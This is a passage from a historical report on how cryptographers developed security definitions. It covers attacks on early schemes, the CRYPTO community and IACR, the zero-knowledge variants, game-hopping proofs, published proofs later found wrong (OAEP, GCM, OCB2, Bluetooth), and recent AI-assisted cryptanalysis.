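These breaks did less for definitions than Lipton's had. They showed that disguising an easy problem is a poor way to get a hard one, but cryptographers already knew that an eavesdropper shouldn't be able to read the message. The scheme also had a smaller flaw, closer to the one in mental poker. In the example, two of the published numbers are odd (3 and 9) and two are even. The ciphertext 24 is even, so the sender must have used both odd numbers or neither, which means the first and third bits are equal. Odlyzko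 says that this leaked bit made people suspicious, but that nobody ever found a way to exploit it.

That bit alone makes the scheme insecure under Goldwasser and Micali's definition, and a student could find it in minutes. The knapsack scheme would therefore have failed the definition years before Shamir broke it. RSA in its original form would also have failed, although nobody had found a practical way to recover RSA keys. Failing the definition shows that a scheme leaks some information, but not how much an attacker can do with it.

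### How definitions help attackers

Cryptographers wrote the first definitions in response to attacks, and later definitions made attacks easier to find. Rogaway gives the example of authenticated encryption, which provides both privacy and protection from tampering. For decades, people combined a separate method for each, and almost nobody realized that the combination needed its own definition, though some combinations are insecure. A definition appeared in 2000, and soon afterwards Charanjit Jutla designed a scheme that achieved both goals with little more computation than privacy alone requires.

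The US National Security Agency (NSA) then released a fast scheme of its own, called dual counter mode. Rogaway read the description, broke the scheme in less than a day and privately told the US standards agency. Donescu, Gligor and Wagner also broke it right away. Rogaway's explanation is that those who broke the scheme knew the definition and the NSA's cryptographers didn't.

His explanation is plausible because the definition specifies exactly what an attacker must look for. In its authenticity game, the attacker can ask for encryptions of messages it chooses, and wins by producing any new ciphertext that the receiver accepts as genuine. The forged message doesn't have to make sense or be useful. The attacker can therefore ignore the key and look for a way to alter or recombine valid ciphertexts without the receiver noticing. Rogaway adds that the first person to define a complicated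 goal usually also breaks all the existing schemes for it, with little effort.

The episode doesn't show how much was due to the definition and how much to the skill of the people using it. Rogaway had helped write it and had spent years on closely related problems, so he might have broken the scheme quickly even without the definition. But the NSA also employed many skilled cryptographers, and they missed a flaw that two groups outside the agency found almost immediately.

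Cryptographers attacked definitions as well as schemes. In 1995 Bellare and Rogaway published a definition for protocols that distribute session keys, the temporary keys that protect a single conversation. The adversary had to tell a real session key from a random one, and the definition required this test to be its last move. Charles Rackoff soon showed by example that a protocol could meet the definition and still be unsafe in some applications. Bellare and Rogaway traced the problem to that requirement and removed it, so the adversary could keep attacking after the test. Rogaway considers such mistakes normal in first attempts and doesn't think they greatly reduce the value of a good definition.

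### The limits of attack and repair

Breaking schemes is not enough to produce definitions. Governments had employed codebreakers for centuries, and their successes led to better ciphers but not to a definition of security. Most of that work was secret, so outsiders could not learn from it. Knapsack schemes may be a late example of this secrecy. Kolata reported persistent rumours that the NSA had never thought them secure, and an informed source told her that AT&T had chosen a different kind of code on the agency's advice. If so, the NSA's advice protected AT&T while academics kept proposing knapsack schemes.

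Even when everyone publishes, attack and repair can go on indefinitely. Shamir told Kolata that "from now on it will be an infinite game", in which each new variation would be broken and another would replace it. He was largely right. When Odlyzko wrote his history, most knapsack schemes had been broken but a few had survived, and he thought one by Benny Chor and Rivest was among the most attractive. Serge Vaudenay broke its proposed versions in 1998. Each break ruled out a scheme but gave the next designer no way to know when to stop. A definition with a reduction gives designers a goal, although the underlying assumption can still fail.

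The credit system also favours attacks over constructive work, because an attack is much easier to judge. Everyone at Crypto '82 could see that Adleman's answer matched the one in the envelope. New concepts are harder to judge. In 1974 Merkle proposed what became one of the first public-key methods as a term paper at Berkeley. Diffie recounts that the instructor couldn't understand it and asked for a rewrite, and that Merkle eventually dropped the course. Merkle was still trying to publish the idea when he saw a preprint by Diffie and Hellman. Definitions take even longer to earn credit. Rogaway thinks people can judge them properly only in retrospect, by how others use them.

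Some definitions had little to do with breaking a scheme. In Goldwasser and Micali's version of mental poker, the players revealed their secret primes at the end to show that they had played fairly. Nobody had attacked the protocol, but Goldwasser recalls wondering whether a player could prove fair play without revealing the primes, and that question led to the definition of zero knowledge. Other definitions began with engineers who needed something they couldn't quite describe, as in Rogaway's conversations at IBM about the login system Kerberos. Breaking schemes was one good source of questions, and it worked best when the attacker had achieved something clearly unwelcome that no stated goal ruled out.

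### AI systems as cryptanalysts

Until 2026, attacks were limited by the number of people able and willing to look for them. That year, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced the attack on the HAWK signature scheme and a better attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used shared-key cipher. Birch puts the computing cost of the HAWK work at about $100,000. According to SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026), recovering a key for HAWK's smallest test version takes about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. The AES attack covers seven of the cipher's ten rounds and is 200 to 800 times faster than the attack it improves on, but it still needs an impractical amount of data.

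Security definitions are useful for this kind of work because they let a computer check whether an attack has won. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) gave five AI models 191 schemes to attack, most of them entries in past public competitions. A model reads a scheme's source code and submits a program that plays a security game against a controller holding the secret key. The controller then runs the program again with fresh randomness. The scheme counts as broken if the program wins, so no human has to judge whether the attack is interesting or well explained.

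The models broke between 32 and 42 of the 49 schemes that already had practical attacks. They also broke, at full strength, between 6 and 12 of the 142 schemes for which the researchers had found no practical attack. Two models independently found that the same two queries recover the whole 128-bit key of SpoC, an authenticated encryption scheme. Another attack exposed an error in the published security proof of KINDI, a public-key scheme. Some of the other breaks exploited gaps in a scheme's specification rather than flaws in its central idea. The automatic check works only for attacks that a computer can finish, so it can't confirm an attack on seven-round AES that needs about 2⁹⁹ steps.

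In *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, Naskrecki (2026) had AI agents propose and test attacks on published constructions, then decided himself whether the evidence amounted to a break. Eight constructions failed to do what their papers claimed. One was a commitment scheme, which should work like a sealed envelope and prevent the sender from changing a message after committing to it. In this scheme, the sender could open the commitment to reveal any message. In each of the eight cases, the fault lay in what the designers had built on their hardness assumption rather than in the assumption itself. Three other targets survived, though with narrower guarantees than a casual reader might expect.

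Results like these make it less likely that a scheme looks secure only because few people have examined it. *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (2026) calls this "security by scarcity of human attention" and argues that AI agents can end it. The paper also reports that the agents sometimes give up on a line of attack because earlier publications called it blocked, even if the obstacle applied only to one version of the method.

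Some of the new attacks are not public. OpenAI and Anthropic announced weaknesses on 5 December but are withholding the methods behind them, and they consulted the US government on what to disclose and when. Users can respond to the warning by changing their systems, but other cryptographers can't learn from an attack they haven't seen. Lipton's observation became useful to Goldwasser and Micali because they could see exactly what the encryption had preserved.

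## The early research community, its meetings, courses and textbooks

Goldwasser and Micali came across the mental poker problem near the end of a graduate course that Manuel Blum taught at Berkeley. Much of early cryptography spread this way, through courses, conferences and conversation, because few people worked on it openly and many of them knew each other. A registration list for CRYPTO '81, the first of the annual cryptography conferences in Santa Barbara, California, is one record of who they were.

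### Who registered for CRYPTO '81

Richard Kemmerer and Allen Gersho, professors at the University of California, Santa Barbara, started the Crypto conference with Steve Weinstein of American Express, according to UC Santa Barbara's *The People Behind the Code* (2014). One participant saved the registration list, and IACR's *Registrants at the first Crypto Conference* reproduces it. The list has 102 names, which can be sorted by employer.

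| Employer | Registrants | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| University | 39 | Adleman, Blum, Goldreich, Goldwasser, Hellman, Rivest, Shamir |
| Company | 35 | Diffie (BNR), Merkle (Elxsi), seven people from Bell Labs |
| Government | 16 | Miles Smid (National Bureau of Standards), three people from the NSA |
| Non-profit research body | 6 | Leslie Lamport (SRI), four people from Mitre |
| Press | 1 | Gina Kolata (Science) |
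| None given | 5 | Michael Merritt (Atlanta) |

A few people could be classified differently. The table counts Sandia National Laboratories as government, although a company ran it, and the conference programme lists Merritt with Georgia Tech. However these people are classified, universities supplied well under half the registrants.

The people who would soon write the definitions were a small minority of the attendees. Blum and Goldwasser were the only attendees from Berkeley, and Goldreich came from the Technion in Haifa with his adviser, Shimon Even. Micali and Andrew Yao are not on the list of attendees.

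The programme, which survives in IACR's *Crypto 81 proceedings*, had 36 talks in four sessions. The subjects included electronic mail, passwords, speech scrambling, chip cards and the market for encryption products. A few talks came closer to the later theory. Shamir spoke on generating pseudorandom sequences, and Blum on how two people who don't trust each other can toss a coin by telephone. At the rump session, an informal series of short talks, Rivest offered "ill-formed thoughts" on another protocol problem and submitted no paper. The university published the papers as a technical report, without refereeing.

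Most participants at the CRYPTO conferences stayed in student dormitories, and Kemmerer told UC Santa Barbara that important discussions took place in the lounges and on walks around the campus. Attendance was about 100 at first, peaked at 500 around 2000, and later settled at 300 to 400. So the field's main meeting was still small enough for such discussions by the time cryptographers had agreed on most of their definitions.

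### The IACR and the division of work between conferences

By 1982 there were enough cryptography conferences that they conflicted with one another. *Accounts of IACR Formation* collects three notices from the time, one by David Kahn, a historian of codes. David Chaum, who organised CRYPTO '82, proposed an international organisation in his opening remarks. Attendees nominated a planning committee of seven, which met on the last day and chose the working title "International Association for Cryptologic Research", or IACR. The members were Chaum, who was the only one with a university post, Diffie, Kahn, Ernie Brickell, Henry Beker, Robert Jueneman and Stephen Kent.

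The association planned to coordinate the dates and programmes of meetings, run some of them, and publish a bulletin. None of the three notices mentions refereeing or definitions of security. The committee planned a European meeting in Udine, Italy, for March 1983 and the next CRYPTO for that August. UC Santa Barbara credits Chaum with starting the IACR almost singlehandedly. The notices are consistent with the idea being his, but six other people helped set up the association.

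Papers with the most new theory usually went to STOC and FOCS, the two main yearly conferences in theoretical computer science, both older than CRYPTO. Goldwasser and Micali's definition of encryption appeared at STOC in 1982, and zero knowledge followed in 1985. CRYPTO and Eurocrypt, the European series, accepted papers on every kind of cryptography, from cipher designs and attacks to proofs. Bellare and Rogaway published their definition of key exchange at CRYPTO in 1993. Researchers could therefore present a definition at STOC or FOCS to theorists, who could judge it by its ideas even if it had no immediate use, and meet engineers from Bell Labs and IBM at CRYPTO.

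The Theory of Cryptography Conference and the IACR's ePrint archive came too late to influence most of the definitions, which were already in print. The conference began in 2004, and its steering committee in the 2000s, which Goldreich chaired, included Goldwasser, Micali and Bellare. The IACR opened the archive in 2000 to succeed a smaller online library from 1996, and authors can post papers there without waiting for referees. Ran Canetti used it that year for his general protocol framework, which FOCS published in 2001.

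### From Blum's students to Bellare and Rogaway

Micali recalls in Stephen Ibaraki's *Interview with Silvio Micali* (2016) that he and Goldwasser both studied under Blum, and that Rivest then hired them both at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). At MIT, Micali mentored Rogaway, and Bellare was Rogaway's fellow student. Rogaway already knew Blum's way of thinking. He says in Gerardo Con Diaz's *Oral History Interview with Phillip Rogaway* (2024) that as a Berkeley undergraduate he happened on Blum's class on NP-completeness and then took whatever Blum taught.

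A second line ran through Israel, where Goldreich took his doctorate under Even in 1983 with a thesis on the security of cryptographic protocols, according to his CV at the Weizmann Institute. The two lines were already connected by then, because Micali had heard Even lecture at a summer school in Lecce, and Even had persuaded him to leave Italy for the United States. Goldreich later became one of Goldwasser and Micali's closest collaborators.

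Most of the people behind the definitions in this report were within two steps of Blum or Even. That made agreement easier, because they had learned the same mathematics and had the same idea of a good problem. It also makes their agreement weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would have been.

### What the setting gave them

Goldwasser attributes Berkeley's productivity to wise mentors, very ambitious peers, and a young field receptive to new models and questions. Blum had a policy of giving students five minutes of his time whenever they needed it, and Goldwasser thinks she and Micali took much more.

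Micali's route to Blum was less direct. He arrived with poor English, did badly in his first courses and decided to go home. Another student, David Lichtenstein, told him to ask Blum to be his adviser, but Blum was busy running the department and put him off. Lichtenstein then suggested that Micali solve a problem that Blum's last student, Michael Sipser, had left open, and taught him the necessary theory over coffee. Micali solved it in a few days, and Blum took him on.

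Micali kept neglecting his coursework. In Richard Karp's class he did no homework, but he and Vijay Vazirani found an algorithm for pairing up the points of a network, which Goldreich still described in 2019 as the fastest known. Karp gave him a B-plus, and Karp and Blum had to persuade the university's committees to let him stay. A stricter department would probably have made him leave before he worked on encryption.

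Yao, who was also at Berkeley, improved one of the definitions. Micali had a way to generate bits that nobody could predict from the earlier ones. Yao proposed a seemingly stronger requirement, that the bits pass every efficient statistical test. The two requirements turned out to be equivalent, but Yao's is easier to apply to other problems. Micali told Ibaraki that he had thought the work was finished, and that he promised himself never to stop generalising too early again.

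At MIT, the theory faculty pooled their grants and paid students from the common fund. Rogaway told Con Diaz that students therefore didn't have to work on a particular topic or with a particular professor. Rogaway and Micali talked in Micali's office, often for many hours.

Rogaway says that in the 1980s Goldwasser and Micali regarded philosophy as the only worthy source of problems. They wanted to find the fundamental mathematical character of privacy and security, and in his account this led to zero knowledge, pseudorandom generators and the definition of public-key encryption. He says practical computer security seemed distant and banal. This fits most of what Goldwasser and Micali say about themselves, although their first question came from a card game and someone else's broken protocol.

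In a group this small, results could spread before anyone wrote them down. Rogaway's first paper at MIT came out of a class in which Micali presented a proof with a mistake in it. Several people in the room helped to find and fix the mistake, and the paper, *Everything Provable is Provable in Zero-Knowledge*, has seven authors. (The MIT library thought the title was a joke and displayed Rogaway's master's thesis under the heading "Humor at MIT".)

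Some early results spread through talks rather than published papers, which gave an advantage to researchers who had attended. Yao never published the details of his protocol for two people to compute a joint result without revealing their inputs. Micali knew them because he had been at the talk, and he later used them in work with Goldreich and Avi Wigderson. Another early result, by Michael Fischer, Micali and Charles Rackoff, was presented at Eurocrypt in April 1984, but the three could not agree on how to write it up, so it never appeared in the proceedings. Other researchers cited it anyway for twelve years, until the Journal of Cryptology printed the original submission. In a note quoted in Claude Crépeau's *Guest Editor's Introduction* (1996), Micali thanks "oral tradition" for the paper's influence.

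### Rejections and blind spots

The young field was less receptive than Goldwasser's description suggests, and the best-documented case is zero knowledge. In *Rejection* (2016), a post on Richard Lipton's blog, his co-author Ken Regan recalls people at a conference in Sweden in August 1983 excitedly telling everyone about Goldwasser and Micali's work on interactive proofs. But STOC and FOCS kept turning their paper down, and Micali joked in his note for the Journal of Cryptology that the most successful approach to zero knowledge in the early 1980s was to publish nothing about it. STOC eventually accepted the paper for 1985, with Rackoff as third author.

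Micali told Ibaraki that conferences rejected the paper five times, or maybe four. He and Goldwasser changed the title and abstract so that referees wouldn't recognise the paper. STOC and FOCS each meet once a year, so even if they first submitted it to STOC 1983, those two conferences could have rejected it at most four times before 1985. If there were five rejections, at least one came from somewhere else, but Micali calls his memory foggy and may have miscounted.

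Goldreich blames the early misunderstandings on the novelty of the ideas, not on their presentation. But the opening of Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff's *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* may help explain why the paper was placed in a session on formal verification. The first sentence introduces "a new theorem-proving procedure". The abstract of the journal version, *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989), begins instead with the point that a proof usually reveals more than the truth of the theorem.

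Micali and his co-authors could have lost priority during the delay, because László Babai presented a closely related kind of interactive proof at the same conference in 1985. They had been explaining zero knowledge in talks for years, but Micali says that acceptance by a major conference really helped the ideas take over.

Other work by the same people met similar resistance. Goldreich recalls that researchers took a couple of years to understand the encryption paper, and that many thought the 1984 result on signatures was impossible. Even Johan Håstad, a co-author of the *Everything Provable* paper, at first thought a later model of theirs, with several provers, was artificial. The definitions still spread, and the delays were short compared with the twenty years the whole process took. But people remember the cases that ended well, so this history would leave out an equally good definition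 that its authors abandoned after conferences rejected it.

The group's taste in problems did more lasting damage. When Rogaway went to IBM in 1991, he found that theorists had ignored all of shared-key cryptography. IBM engineers needed to authenticate messages arriving at a gigabit per second, and nobody in his community had worked on the problem. As a student at MIT, he had never heard of Kerberos, the login system developed there. Shared-key encryption is the oldest kind, but its definition came fifteen years after the public-key one, even though it was a straightforward adaptation. Rogaway blames what he calls cultural issues. He has an interest in saying so, since he and Bellare were among those who filled the gap, but the dates support him, and the problem was not too hard for the theorists who ignored it.

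### Blum's course

Blum's 1981 course, CS 271, was about number theory. It covered greatest common divisors, factoring, tests for primes, and the Legendre and Jacobi symbols, always with attention to how fast one could compute them. It ended with four papers on cryptography, which Micali remembers taking up the last three lectures. Goldwasser lists Diffie and Hellman's paper, the RSA paper, one by Michael Rabin, and Shamir's break of the Merkle–Hellman knapsack. She can't be quite right about that one, because Shamir found his attack in the spring of 1982. The fourth paper may have been Merkle and Hellman's own paper on the knapsack, but Goldwasser couldn't find her notes for those lectures.

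The course gave Goldwasser and Micali their problem and most of the tools to solve it. They found quadratic residuosity by looking through the few problems the course had covered. Micali thinks it helped that they knew so little, because a few problems are easy to search through, provided the right one is among them.

Micali also recalls that Blum would begin an argument, lose the thread and look so anguished that the students suggested ways to continue, until they had worked out the proof themselves. Micali says he tries to copy this, but he pretends to have a backache because he is bad at pretending to be lost. Rogaway also modelled his teaching on Blum's. Micali's earlier teacher in Rome, Luciano De Vito, had made his students find the definitions of mathematical analysis for themselves before they proved anything, so Micali came to cryptography with unusual practice in finding definitions,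 which the field needed.

### From handbooks of algorithms to textbooks of definitions

Few people could study with Blum or Micali, so the rest needed books, and the early books on cryptography mostly taught methods. Dorothy Denning, who was also on the CRYPTO '81 list, published *Cryptography and Data Security* in 1982, too early to include the new definitions. Bruce Schneier's *Applied Cryptography*, first published in the early 1990s, has a chapter on DES and prints source code at the back. A programmer could learn from it how a cipher works and who had attacked it. The *Handbook of Applied Cryptography* (1996), by Alfred Menezes, Paul van Oorschot and Scott Vanstone, is more mathematical but still largely a catalogue of numbered algorithms. Goldwasser and Micali's scheme appears near the end of the *Handbook*'s chapter on public-key encryption, as one method among many.

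In the same year, Goldwasser and Bellare began teaching a one-week summer course at MIT, and their lecture notes circulated widely. In the notes, they define pseudorandom generators, encryption, message authentication and signatures before considering which schemes meet the definitions. They also combine the asymptotic theory of one-way functions with Bellare and Rogaway's concrete treatment of block ciphers, two styles that had been separate. Goldreich's *Foundations of Cryptography* followed a few years later, mainly for readers who want the theory in full.

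Jonathan Katz and Yehuda Lindell wrote *Introduction to Modern Cryptography* (2007) for a broader audience. It starts from three principles: define security formally, state the assumptions precisely, and prove that the scheme meets the definition. Dan Boneh and Victor Shoup's *A Graduate Course in Applied Cryptography*, which is free online, covers much of the practical material of the old handbooks, but it defines security for each kind of scheme using a game and an attacker's advantage in that game. Students who learn encryption from either book see the definition of security before they see ciphers such as DES, so they already know what a cipher is supposed to achieve when they study one.

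These books came out after researchers had settled most of the definitions, so they can't have caused the original agreement, but they spread it to people who had never been to CRYPTO. Textbook writers also had to decide what a term would mean when used without a qualifier, which research papers could leave open.

### How zero knowledge got its default meaning

Goldwasser and Micali's two definitions of secure encryption were equivalent, and Micali says researchers later found a third and a fourth that were equivalent too. He compares this to the 1930s, when several definitions of computation turned out to describe the same thing. Because the encryption definitions were equivalent, a textbook author could use whichever one made the proofs shortest.

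The early definitions of zero knowledge were not equivalent. By 1986 the idea was well enough known for Blum to present it to the International Congress of Mathematicians, in *How to Prove a Theorem So No One Else Can Claim It* (Blum, 1986), leaving the formal definition to his former students' paper. A year later, Stuart Haber's *The Theory of Minimum-Knowledge Protocols* (1987) noted that several slightly different definitions were in print and proposed a uniform one. The name varied too. Haber wrote of "minimum knowledge", and Gilles Brassard, Chaum and Crépeau of "minimum disclosure".

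Goldreich set out the main versions in a survey, *Probabilistic Proof Systems* (Goldreich, 1994). All of them compare two outputs. One is what a verifier V* produces after talking to the prover P about a true claim x. The other is what an efficient algorithm M*, usually called a simulator, produces from x alone. If the outputs are similar for every efficient V*, the verifier has gained nothing from the conversation, because it could have run the simulator instead. The versions differ in what "similar" means:

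- In perfect zero knowledge, (P, V*)(x) and M*(x) have exactly the same probability distribution.
- In almost-perfect zero knowledge, the two distributions may differ by a negligible amount.
- In computational zero knowledge, the distributions may differ by any amount, as long as no efficient algorithm can tell them apart.

Goldreich's main example shows why the choice matters. A prover wants to convince a verifier that each point of a network can be given one of three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour, without revealing the colouring. The prover shuffles the three colours at random (all the reds might become blue, for example) and puts each point's colour in a locked box. The verifier picks a line, and the prover opens the boxes at its two ends. The verifier accepts if the colours differ.

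If no valid colouring exists, at least one line must have the same colour at both ends, or something other than a colour in one of its boxes. For example, a network of four points with a line between every pair has six lines and can't be validly coloured with three colours, so each round catches a cheating prover with probability at least 1/6. After 50 rounds with fresh shuffles, the prover's chance of escaping is at most (5/6)⁵⁰, or about 1 in 9,000.

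An honest prover reveals only two different random colours in each round, and the verifier could have made those up. A simulator can fake a round without knowing a colouring. It guesses which line the verifier will choose, puts two different random colours in the boxes at its two ends and anything in the others, and starts again if the guess was wrong. With real locked boxes, nobody could distinguish the result from a genuine round, so the proof would be perfect zero knowledge.

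On a computer, the boxes are commitments, which work like sealed envelopes. The commitments in Goldreich's construction depend on their contents, but no efficient algorithm can determine how. A faked round therefore differs from a real one in its unopened boxes, which makes the proof zero knowledge only in the computational sense.

This weaker, computational version covers far more claims. Three-colouring is NP-complete, so a prover can translate any NP claim into a claim about colouring a network. If one-way functions exist, every NP claim therefore has a computational zero-knowledge proof. The stronger versions are unlikely to cover as much, because even almost-perfect proofs exist only for a class of problems that probably leaves out much of NP. Goldreich describes the computational version as the most liberal of the three and calls it simply "zero knowledge". His textbook keeps that convention,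 so an author who wants one of the stronger versions has to say so.

The definition was not yet safe to use, because it compared outputs only for a verifier that starts with nothing but the claim. In the colouring proof, the verifier enters the second round with a record of the first, and the original definition did not guarantee that this record would be useless. The standard repair gives the verifier and the simulator the same extra input, which stands for anything the verifier might already know, and requires their outputs to be similar whatever that input is. With this repair, a proof remains zero knowledge when the parties repeat it one round after another. The repair doesn't cover proofs that run at the same time, which Goldreich describes as the hardest case.

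## How proofs are written, refereed and found wrong

By the time textbooks began with definitions, conference referees wanted papers to do so too. Koblitz and Menezes (2019), in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, write that proofs became central in the late 1990s and that anyone who proposes a new protocol without one should expect sharp criticism and rejection.

### What a referee expects

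A paper that proposes a scheme has to describe it in full, define what counts as breaking it, state its assumptions, and give a reduction. The proof should end in a bound on the adversary's advantage. *Sequences of Games* (Shoup, 2004) proves that this advantage is at most ε₁ + ε₂ for a version of ElGamal that hides each message with a hashed secret value. ε₁ measures how well an efficient algorithm can tell gˣʸ from a random power of g when it sees gˣ and gʸ, and ε₂ measures how well one can tell the hashed value from random bits. A referee can see from the bound which two assumptions the scheme depends on.

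The size of the bound matters too. If a reduction loses a factor of 2⁴⁰, breaking the scheme could be 2⁴⁰ times easier than solving the hard problem, and users would need longer keys to make up for it.

Omitting a step from a protocol's description can be as harmful as making an error in its proof. When Hugo Krawczyk redesigned the MQV key-exchange protocol, he dropped a check on public keys because it seemed unnecessary for his proof. MQV's designers had added that check to stop a known attack. Menezes and others later found flaws in Krawczyk's proof, and the old attack worked on some versions of the new protocol.

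These expectations probably helped cryptographers converge on shared definitions. A referee can quickly judge a proof that uses a familiar definition, while an author who invents a definition has to defend both the definition and the proof.

### Changing one game into another

As schemes grew more complicated, their proofs became hard to follow. Bellare and Rogaway, quoted by Koblitz and Menezes, wrote that many proofs had become "essentially unverifiable". Their remedy was game-hopping, in which the proof starts with the real security game and changes it in small steps until the adversary obviously can't win. If the adversary's chance of success barely changes at any step, it can't have been high at the start. Goldwasser and Micali had already done something similar in 1982, when they changed one message into another a bit at a time.

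Shoup sorts the steps into three types. Some replace one object with another that is assumed to be indistinguishable from it by any efficient algorithm, so an efficient adversary that detected the change would refute the assumption. Others only rewrite the game in an equivalent form. In the third type, the two games run identically unless a bad event occurs, so the adversary's chance of winning differs between them by at most the probability of that event.

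The proof of this last fact takes a few lines. Let A be the event that the adversary outputs 1 in the first game, B the same event in the second game, and F the bad event. When F doesn't happen, A and B coincide, so those cases cancel in the subtraction:

Pr[A] − Pr[B] = Pr[A and F] − Pr[B and F].

Both terms on the right lie between 0 and Pr[F], so they differ by at most Pr[F].

Bellare and Rogaway, in *The Security of Triple Encryption and a Framework for Code-Based Game-Playing Proofs*, write each game as a short program. The program sets a flag called "bad" just before two games diverge, so a reader can compare them line by line. Shoup treats games as probability spaces and considers the choice between the two styles mostly a matter of taste. He also warns that the method only organises a proof, and that the ideas have to come from elsewhere.

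### Replacing a permutation with a function

The standard example concerns block ciphers. With its key fixed, a block cipher on n-bit blocks is a permutation, so different inputs always give different outputs, which makes decryption possible. But proofs are often simpler if every new input gives an independent random output, as with a random function. Authors therefore replace the permutation with a random function and have to account for the difference.

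In both games the adversary asks for the outputs on up to q different inputs. For each input, the game draws a random n-bit string. The function game returns that string, and the permutation game does the same unless it has returned the string before, in which case it sets the flag and draws again from the unused strings. The games are identical until a draw repeats an earlier output.

The first draw can't repeat anything, the second repeats an output with probability at most 1/2ⁿ, the third with probability at most 2/2ⁿ, and so on. The probability of any repeat is at most

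(0 + 1 + 2 + … + (q − 1)) / 2ⁿ = q(q − 1)/2ⁿ⁺¹.

For 128-bit blocks, as in AES, and 2³² queries (about 69 gigabytes of data), the bound is about 2⁻⁶⁵, which an author can safely ignore. For the 64-bit blocks of DES, the same number of queries gives a bound of about one half. This reflects a real weakness, because *Pseudorandom Functions*, a set of course notes by Bellare and Rogaway, shows that an adversary who looks for repeated outputs gets an advantage of at least 0.3 × q(q − 1)/2ⁿ, or about 0.3 in this case.

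Even this short proof is easy to get wrong. *Programming Language Techniques for Cryptographic Proofs* (Barthe, Grégoire and Zanella-Béguelin, 2010) reports that the standard earlier proof, by Russell Impagliazzo and Steven Rudich, contained a subtle error. One tempting but wrong argument, which the course notes set as an exercise, is that a random function without repeats is a random permutation, so the adversary should output 1 equally often against a permutation and in those runs against a function that contain no repeat.

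A cipher on one-bit blocks is enough to refute this. Suppose the adversary queries 0. If the answer is 0, it outputs 1 and stops. Otherwise it queries 1 and then outputs 0. Against a permutation, it outputs 1 half the time. Against a function, half of the runs stop after one query and can't contain a repeat, and half of the rest contain one. Three quarters of the runs are therefore free of repeats, and the adversary outputs 1 in two thirds of those. The argument fails because the adversary uses the first answer to decide whether to make a second query, but the bound is still true.

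### Errors that referees missed

OAEP scrambles a message with random bits before encrypting it with RSA or another trapdoor function. Bellare and Rogaway published it in 1994 with a proof that treats hash functions as random functions, and cryptographers believed the proof covered chosen-ciphertext attacks. Seven years later, Shoup found a gap in the proof, which he described in *OAEP Reconsidered*. The reduction has to answer the adversary's requests for decryptions without knowing the secret key, and the original argument didn't cover requests made after the adversary had seen its target ciphertext. Shoup also proved that no reduction of the usual kind could fill the gap if the trapdoor function was merely one-way.

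After the original proof of OAEP's security failed, Fujisaki, Okamoto and colleagues (2004), who first presented their repair in 2001, proved OAEP secure under a stronger assumption, that an attacker can't recover even a particular part of the trapdoor function's input. For RSA, this follows from the ordinary assumption that an attacker can't recover the whole input, so people who used OAEP with RSA didn't have to replace it.

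GCM is a widely used method of authenticated encryption, which David McGrew and John Viega designed in 2004 and the US standards agency recommended in 2007. It feeds successive counter values through a block cipher to produce random-looking bits that hide the text. Each message's counter starts from a nonce, a number that the sender uses only once. If two messages share a counter value, the same bits hide two pieces of text. The designers' proofs of privacy and authenticity relied on a lemma about how likely this is, and *Breaking and Repairing GCM Security Proofs* (Iwata, Ohashi and Minematsu, 2012) showed that the lemma was false.

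The error went uncorrected for eight years, but again the scheme survived. Iwata and colleagues proved new bounds, weaker than the originals, and better bounds for 96-bit nonces, the length that TLS uses. The repair introduced a constant of 2²², which *GCM Security Bounds Reconsidered* (Niwa, Ohashi and colleagues, 2015) later reduced to 32. The paper did this by avoiding a step also used in the permutation example, simply adding up the probabilities of individual collisions.

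Rogaway published the authenticated-encryption scheme OCB2 in 2004, with a proof that it met a security definition he had helped to write. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adopted the scheme in 2009. In 2018, Inoue and Minematsu's *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* showed that it did not meet the definition. An attacker who saw the encryption of a single message, and already knew almost all of that message, could forge another. With more queries, the attacker could forge nearly any message. The theorem about OCB2's main component was correct, but it held only if the component was used in a certain way, and OCB2 violated that condition. The proof of OCB2's security therefore failed, fourteen years after it was published.

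Koblitz and Menezes list ten other notable proofs with errors, including those for OAEP and GCM. By their count, seven of the ten appeared at Crypto or Eurocrypt. By the dates they give, six of the errors stood for seven years or more. Bellare, Rogaway or both co-wrote four of the papers, so inexperience isn't the explanation. One of the four, the triple-encryption paper that set out the game-playing framework, had errors that Peter Gaži and Ueli Maurer corrected in 2009. The list includes only known errors in proofs for prominent protocols, so it can't show how common errors are.

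Koblitz and Menezes's explanation is mostly about incentives. Cryptographers publish mainly at conferences, where authors and referees both work to tight deadlines. Authors usually put the proof in an appendix that referees aren't expected to read, and people get credit for writing papers rather than checking them. The volume of work has also grown. The ePrint archive received fewer than four papers a week in 2002 and about 24 in 2018.

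Cryptographers do get credit for finding an error after publication, much as they do for breaking a scheme. The correction to GCM's security proof was published at CRYPTO. Mridul Nandi of the Indian Statistical Institute and his co-authors have found errors in the proofs of many schemes, including XLS, which its designers then withdrew. For widely used schemes, this later scrutiny seems to have tested proofs better than refereeing did, but it often took most of a decade.

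### The dispute over the word "proof"

Neal Koblitz, one of the inventors of elliptic-curve cryptography, and Menezes, a co-author of the *Handbook of Applied Cryptography*, have criticised provable security since 2004. They object first to the word "proof". Outsiders take it to mean complete certainty and expect a proof to be too technical for them to question. Koblitz and Menezes prefer the word "argument", because people expect to examine an argument and perhaps reject it. They fear that a claimed proof discourages further study of a protocol, since the protocol then seems to need none.

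Their second objection is that the models leave out real attacks. In 2001, the year Shoup found the gap in the OAEP proof, James Manger attacked a version of RSA with OAEP by observing the error messages from failed decryptions or how long those decryptions took. The usual definition does not give the adversary access to either kind of information.

One of their examples is Bluetooth. Two devices agree on a key by exchanging points on an elliptic curve, each with an x and a y coordinate. They then display a six-digit number, and the owner checks that the two displays match. In 2009, Yehuda Lindell published what he called a "rigorous proof" of this protocol. Nine years later, Eli Biham and Lior Neumann intercepted the points and changed each y coordinate to zero. The displays still matched, because the devices computed the six digits from the x coordinates alone. The altered points made the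 shared key zero whenever both devices had picked even secret numbers, so the attack worked a quarter of the time. Lindell's proof missed the attack because it treated points as abstract objects without coordinates and assumed that the devices computed the six digits from the whole point, which would have exposed the change.

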